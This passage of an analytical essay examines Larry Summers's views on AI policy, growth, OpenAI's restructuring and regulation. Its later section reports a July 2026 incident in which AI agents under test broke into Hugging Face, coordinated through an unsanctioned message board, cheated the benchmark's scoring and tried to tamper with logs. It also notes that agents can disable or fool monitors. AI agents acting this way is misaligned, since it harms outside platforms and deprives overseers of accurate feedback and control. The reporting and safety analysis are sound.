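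That is an argument for combining public authority with private expertise, and it was inspired by a government project. The American state has taken over a dangerous new technology before and later given up part of its control. In 1946 Congress put a federal commission in charge of nuclear technology, and in 1954 it let private companies build civilian reactors. Summers could reply that a bomb has one use and one customer, while AI has millions of both. That is a good reason not to nationalise all of AI, but it doesn't settle what to do with the few laboratories that build the most capable systems.

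His stronger objection to nationalisation was practical. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the US government was not "remotely set up to deal with these issues in a thoughtful way". He said the antitrust officials who deal with big technology companies had met the national security officials who deal with the same companies only at cocktail parties, though he admitted that this was "more colorful than true". Still, a government this unprepared would be bad at both running a nationalised AI laboratory and regulating private ones, so his call for a strong public role is partly a call to build a more capable government first.

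### Closeness and lock-in

Walker asked Summers how Bill Clinton would have approached AGI. Summers said that both Clinton and Obama had understood that complicated problems need "evolutionary rather than revolutionary solutions", tried through several channels. He said government should know what is going on and have close relationships with the main companies. But it should be careful about setting up a single structure to steer AI in one direction, because choosing the wrong direction can be very damaging.

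He had explained at the Council that such mistakes last because a policy creates businesses that depend on it and then fight to keep it. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Summers's example was the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. The law was meant to protect national security, and a century later, he said, it still raises fuel prices in New England.

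This is a serious reason to be cautious about creating an AI agency with fixed powers while the technology is changing every few months. But the same trap makes it harder to regulate later if the government waits to see which structure works best. Companies that grow large without regulation, and investors who bought shares assuming none was coming, will resist it as firmly as shipowners resist repeal of the Jones Act. The derivatives market had grown in this way by 1998, when Summers cited its size as a reason not to unsettle it.

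In 2023 Summers had worried about bank supervisors who said "we" when they meant the bank. Officials who work closely with AI companies, and rely on them for information and perhaps for their next job, could pick up the same habit, and Summers did not tell Walker how to prevent it.

### Spies and blueprints

Walker also raised espionage, saying that Soviet agents had penetrated the atomic bomb project almost from the start and that China was surely doing the same to the leading AI laboratories. Summers agreed that security was of "overwhelming importance" but did not want to seal the laboratories off. He argued that the open flow of information had kept the United States ahead of the more closed Soviet Union, and that too much secrecy could "chill our own capacity to make progress". He also doubted how much spies could learn, since Americans in the early 1800s could get blueprints for British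 textile mills and still struggled to make the factories work.

The textile example fits the training of large models, which depends on experience that engineers rarely write down. It fits finished models less well, because a trained model is a set of files that anyone with a copy, enough computing power and ordinary skill can run. Earlier in the interview, Summers had used the same textile mills to make nearly the opposite point. He expected AI to spread know-how between countries much faster, so that "what's known anywhere is likely to be known everywhere".

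Theft also weakens the case against slowing down. If a rival can steal the best model from a careful developer in the lead, each advance by that developer partly helps the rival, and hurrying does less to preserve the lead. Tighter security would strengthen the "cede the field" argument, so anyone who relies on it has more reason than most to accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

### The public benefit corporation

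OpenAI was then considering whether to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Walker asked how this would change OpenAI's incentives. Summers answered that such a company "can have all the incentives to responsible stewardship that a not-for-profit can". He cited non-profit hospitals as evidence that commercial motives could dominate a non-profit too. He attributed the possible change to legal limits on non-profits that control businesses and to the need to raise capital, and denied that it reflected any wish to move away from the public interest.

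The word "can" weakens his claim. A non-profit's directors must put its mission first, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they do not. The directors of a public benefit corporation must only balance the mission against profit, and in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, it is shareholders who can sue them over that balance, and shareholders have little reason to object to high profits. The example of hospitals does not support his claim either, because if commercial motives can take over an institution that the law forbids to distribute profits, they should more easily take over one that exists partly to make them. A few months earlier he had told the Council that it was a "quite substantial strength" of OpenAI to have a mission other than maximizing shareholder value, and that he would be surprised if the mission were "entirely redefined" in those terms. A public benefit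 corporation meets that standard, but so would a company that gave profit most of the weight.

OpenAI first planned for the non-profit to give up control, but reversed course in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It completed its restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Summers was still on the board then and left the next month (Metz 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). The company could now raise capital in a new way while the non-profit kept control, so the legal limits Summers had mentioned did not force a choice between the two. Public officials helped bring about that result, which is some evidence for his view that government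 should be closely involved and some evidence against relying on corporate form alone.

### Helping hands

In *The Economics of AI*, an interview published on 18 December 2024 by the medical journal podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Summers described his lifelong position on markets and government as a middle ground. He said that the "invisible hand" of the market cannot do everything, that the "heavy hands" of government are dangerous, and that policymakers should look for ways to offer "helping hands". He also stated a "strong presumption" in favor of giving people what they want unless there is a compelling downside. This presumption is close to the burden of proof he had set in 1998, and it works best for products whose harms show up early and mainly affect the buyer.

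Summers said that AI increases economies of scale and what economists call non-convexities, which may make "the pure invisible hand less effective". The standard proof that competitive markets use resources efficiently assumes that a firm cannot keep lowering its costs just by growing. Training a large AI model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs little, so the biggest companies have an advantage and a few of them may come to dominate the market. That gives governments a reason to intervene even if AI is perfectly safe. The danger to outsiders is a separate reason, because many small competitors could create it as easily as a monopoly.

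The hosts asked about the 2023 crisis at OpenAI on behalf of doctors who had come to depend on its models. Summers said with "extremely high" confidence that none of the issues behind Altman's dismissal concerned the safety of OpenAI's products, and attributed the dismissal to "complicated issues of personality" between Altman and the old board. His statement about product safety matches the WilmerHale summary, but his description of the conflict is milder than the "breakdown in trust" the summary described.

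The hosts also asked whose values AI models end up with, given that companies use human ratings to train them. This was the closest the conversation came to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Summers called the hosts' question "very deep" and answered it for medicine. He thought AI would make the diagnosis and people would make the choices that followed, and he expected those choices to remain with people "for quite some time to come". Yet he had told the same hosts that within a year or two AI would probably take over many of the tasks of the people who write its software, who also make choices about values.

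## Growth, planning and fast feedback, 2025 and after

By September 2025 Summers thought AI was about to take over much of the work of building AI. In an interview with Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, he said leading AI companies already expected it to replace a substantial part of their programming and research staff within "months rather than years". When Walker had asked him eleven months earlier how much of AI researchers' work AI would be doing in five years, he said only that anything under 25 percent or over 75 percent would surprise him.

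In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Summers had told Walker that it set AI apart from fire and electricity. He now added a rough timeframe, telling Brunnermeier that it raised the probability of "a very profound kind of discontinuity" within the next decade. He was open to the idea that progress would speed up greatly in many fields, but not confident of it.

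Summers compared the change AI might bring with what his own family had lived through. His grandmother, who died in 1973, saw electric power, indoor plumbing, cinema and television arrive. In her lifetime, the death of a child, niece or nephew went from something nearly every woman experienced to a rarity. He thought ordinary life had changed far less in his own 70 years, but that AI gave his one-year-old granddaughter a good chance of living through change more like what his grandmother saw.

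His own research partly supports this account of the past. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and Summers studied more than a century of data and found that the mix of American jobs had begun to change more slowly, because older disruptions went deeper than recent ones. That slowdown may be over, since in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) the same economists described a labor market that had been changing very rapidly since the pandemic. They left open whether the faster pace would last.

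Summers placed himself between two camps. He said that people at the cutting edge of AI research talked of 10 percent productivity growth and 25 percent unemployment and would find his views "rather limited", while many conventional economists expected less than he did. Some economists go further. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at Anthropic, warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

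### Why growth might not explode

Summers gave different answers to two scenarios that Walker had put to him. In one, AI raises average growth to ten times its present rate. Summers estimated that productivity would then double every four years, which he found "hard to imagine" because it takes so long to put up a building or make a plan, though he thought a substantial acceleration was possible.

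In Walker's other scenario, growth rises every year because AI keeps improving the research that improves AI. Summers replied that when an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and people spend less on its output unless they buy a great deal more of it. If the price halves and people buy 50 percent more, their spending falls by a quarter.

He borrowed an example from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Lighting improved by 8 or 10 percent a year for many decades. Candle-making was a significant industry in the 19th century, but nobody now thinks of lighting as an important part of the economy, even though children play baseball under floodlights. Activities that need human time become a larger share of the economy instead. Summers gave the example of twenty minutes of intimacy between two people, which he said will always take twenty minutes.

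The economy's growth rate is an average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by how much people spend on each. The figures below are invented to show the effect and are not Summers's.

| Fast sector's share of the economy | Growth in the fast sector | Growth elsewhere | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 1.95% |
| 5% | 77% | 1% | 4.8% |

A sector that grows 20 percent a year adds much less to total growth once its share has dropped from 20 percent to 5 percent. To make up for the smaller share, it would have to grow 77 percent a year. No farm or lamp factory could grow that fast, but an industry that improves its own means of improvement might, and Walker had asked about that possibility.

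The share might also fail to shrink. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending rises by half, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In 2024 Summers thought it "almost inevitable" that slow, human activities would make up a growing share of the economy. In 2025 he told Brunnermeier that anyone highly confident about how demand would respond to new technologies in the very long run was very likely making a mistake. Daniel (2024) reported in *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member* that Summers had also said AI could eventually replace "almost all" forms of labor. If so, fewer slow activities would remain to hold down average growth. Summers's argument is a good reason to doubt that growth will explode, but it does not rule out an explosion.

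Summers's argument about growth also does not cover danger, which does not depend on how much people spend. Nuclear weapons account for a small part of any large economy but could kill hundreds of millions of people. The falling prices that limit growth in his argument may even add to the risk, because they let more people afford dangerous capabilities. A computer can also copy a program in seconds, far less time than it takes to put up a building.

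### The quarrel with Acemoglu

Summers was cautious about explosive growth but scornful of very low forecasts. Walker asked him about Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and recent Nobel Prize winner who predicted that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6 percent in total over ten years. Acemoglu had roughly multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time by the average saving on each. Summers objected that this left out the possibility that AI would speed up science and improve decisions. He compared it to IBM's supposed conclusion that the world needed only five mainframe computers, and to an AT&T study that did not foresee a million mobile phones.

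Summers was right that a method that adds up savings on existing tasks cannot capture the value of a new drug or a better battery. But he did not estimate how much it misses. The comparisons don't help much, since other technology forecasts have been far too high, and the IBM story is probably a legend.

In March 2024, Summers warned against counting on a "productivity miracle" any time soon, according to Daniel. He was more hopeful by September 2025, when he told Brunnermeier that the anecdotes about AI were stronger and more widespread than those that in 1995 had led Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, to predict faster productivity growth. He added that anecdotes had misled people at other times.

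National statistics do not yet support Summers's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. Faster science would take years to show up in such figures, so this does not prove Acemoglu right.

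Acemoglu has moved somewhat closer to Summers's view. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration of the past year had surprised him and that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. That month he also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement by economists and AI researchers that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the statement had more than 200 signatories at its release and soon had nearly 2,000.

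### Taxes, work and company

Members of Brunnermeier's audience asked how society could share AI's gains fairly. Summers replied that government would have to grow just to work as well as it had in 1990, because it looks after an aging population, provides services whose relative prices have risen, redistributes income and pays interest. He and the economist Natasha Sarin had estimated the extra need at around 5 percent of GDP, though he did not want to rely heavily on that figure. He would first tax those most able to pay, then make more use of broad, European-style taxes to fund more social insurance, such as public pensions.

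Nearly all of these reasons would hold without AI. They support a larger state but do not show how large it should be if AI puts a quarter of the workforce out of a job. Wage taxes would also raise less money just when more people needed help.

Summers was "unconvinced" by a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He doubted that comfort without a vocation makes people happy, citing what he had seen of retirement and of people who inherit large fortunes. He also thought it wasteful to treat everyone alike. A payment is unlikely to change how much an 86-year-old or a severely disabled person works, but it may well change how much a healthy 30-year-old does, so government can be more generous to the first two at less cost. That argument weakens as AI takes over more jobs, because society loses little by paying people not to work if there is no work for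 them to do. Summers admitted that he might have had equally clever arguments against Social Security in 1934.

He was more worried about what AI might do to human contact. He said that food delivery, streaming and AI companions together remove much of the pressure to leave home and meet people, and that this could affect whether people form families and have children. Harm of this kind builds up slowly, and no single product causes it. He believed that humanity owed its progress to its "hive mind", which would suffer if people spent less time together. He would not be surprised if historians in 2300 thought another change of the period had been more important than productivity growth.

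### Companies, China and power

Brunnermeier asked whether Silicon Valley was becoming a state within a state, writing social norms and building its own power plants, and whether the United States had accepted this in order to compete with China. Summers replied that quite a number of companies were competing fiercely to build large models. He said that whenever he heard about monopoly, he would read within hours about overbuilding and ruinous competition, as with the railroads. He thought that Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden, had mostly taken antitrust policy in the wrong direction. When Brunnermeier pressed him on whether power was too concentrated, he answered, "I don't know." He thought the five years it took to repair a short bridge at Harvard were a sign of too little central power.

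Summers's evidence is mostly about markets, but Brunnermeier had also asked about political power. Five companies can compete hard on price and still lobby against the same law. Competition also doesn't ensure that AI is safe, because a company with close rivals has more reason to skip a safety test than a company with none.

Summers thought Americans were overrating China, as they had overrated the Soviet Union in 1960 and Japan in 1990. He considered wealthy Chinese people's efforts to move their money abroad the best single sign of trouble ahead. He stressed that he could be wrong and said he did not know the answer on export controls. If he is right about China, his earlier warning that a pause would "cede the field" is somewhat less persuasive, because a weaker rival is less likely to take the lead while others slow down.

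### Two minds about planning

Brunnermeier then asked whether society was stumbling into all this or choosing its direction. Summers said his view depended on the day of the week. On Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays he worried that profound change was coming and that no theorem showed the result would be good, whether anyone planned it or not. He wasn't sure "market failure" was the right way to think about it, because the situation was so unlike a normal market. Economists use that term for cases such as pollution, where a market that otherwise works well leaves out a cost and a tax or rule can correct the omission.

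He added that there is no theory that "Nash equilibria are good". In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone. His "cede the field" argument implies that an AI race is one, because a company that slows down alone only loses ground. By his own account in 2025, being an equilibrium does not make the race good.

On some days, Summers said, he remembered that "confident planners with strong visions" had done enormous harm. He did not want to study AI's likely effects extensively and then plan society around them, as France had planned in the 1960s. He said such experiments were at least as likely to go wrong as right, and might go "catastrophically wrong". He instinctively preferred "fast feedback and adaptation", in which society watches what happens and corrects it quickly. He had "very little confidence" in this whole area, and his strongest view was that he distrusted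 overconfident people.

He also said that economists should spend more time on such questions and less on matters like liquidity in the derivatives markets. The regulation of those markets is an example of slow feedback. The CFTC first asked about swaps twelve years before a law regulated them, and the financial crisis happened in between.

### When feedback is fast enough

Fast feedback works well for most products. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, customers complain and the company fixes it. This works only if people can see the harm, undo it, and respond before it spreads too far. An incident in July 2026 shows how well advanced AI meets these conditions.

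That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

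Engineers use logs to find out what an agent has done, so tampering with the logs corrupts their feedback. METR (2026) had already found that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them. METR thought monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks.

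Speed is a problem for governments too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. If a company discovered an incident like this one on its first day, 7 July, and both laws covered it, the company would have to tell New York by 10 July, while the agents were still at work. It might have until 22 July to tell California, nine days after the end of the period that the investigators studied. The company could act at once, so the deadlines matter most when it is slow or unwilling to do so.

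The break-in does fit Summers's approach in one important respect, because people remained in control and could learn from it. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. If failures stay small and instructive, correcting them one by one may be enough. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to independent investigation. But nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone or permanently ended human control, and a record of small failures does not guarantee that the first large one will be survivable.

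Safety tests can provide feedback before a system reaches the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that leading models should eventually have to pass tests before release in the United States, according to Guggenheim. This would address much of Summers's worry about planners, since an examiner does not need a vision of future society. But the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, so the testing must also be secure.

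In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek, one of its organizers, said, "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation." He and Summers may disagree less than this suggests, because somebody has to set up the logs, the inspectors and the power to shut a system down before an accident happens, and that takes planning even if nobody plans what AI is for.

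Summers raised another condition himself at the end of the interview, while talking about American politics. He said the United States had often recovered from its mistakes because so many people warned of disaster that the country acted in time. He was less sure this would continue, because people who gave such warnings now risked their livelihoods. The same risk applies inside an AI company, where an employee is usually the first to see a problem.

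### After the board

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after a House committee released more of his emails with Epstein. He cited an earlier decision to step away from public commitments and said he was "excited about the potential of the company", according to Saudi Gazette's *Larry Summers leaves OpenAI board as scrutiny over Epstein emails intensifies* (2025). In February 2026 he announced he would retire from Harvard and said he looked forward "in time" to research and commentary on global economic issues, according to Briefly's *Larry Summers to resign from Harvard after Epstein files revelations*.

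He appears to have made no public statement about AI since he left the board. The organizers' announcement of "We Must Act Now" does not mention him, and his views on the letter, the Hugging Face break-in and the state laws are unknown.
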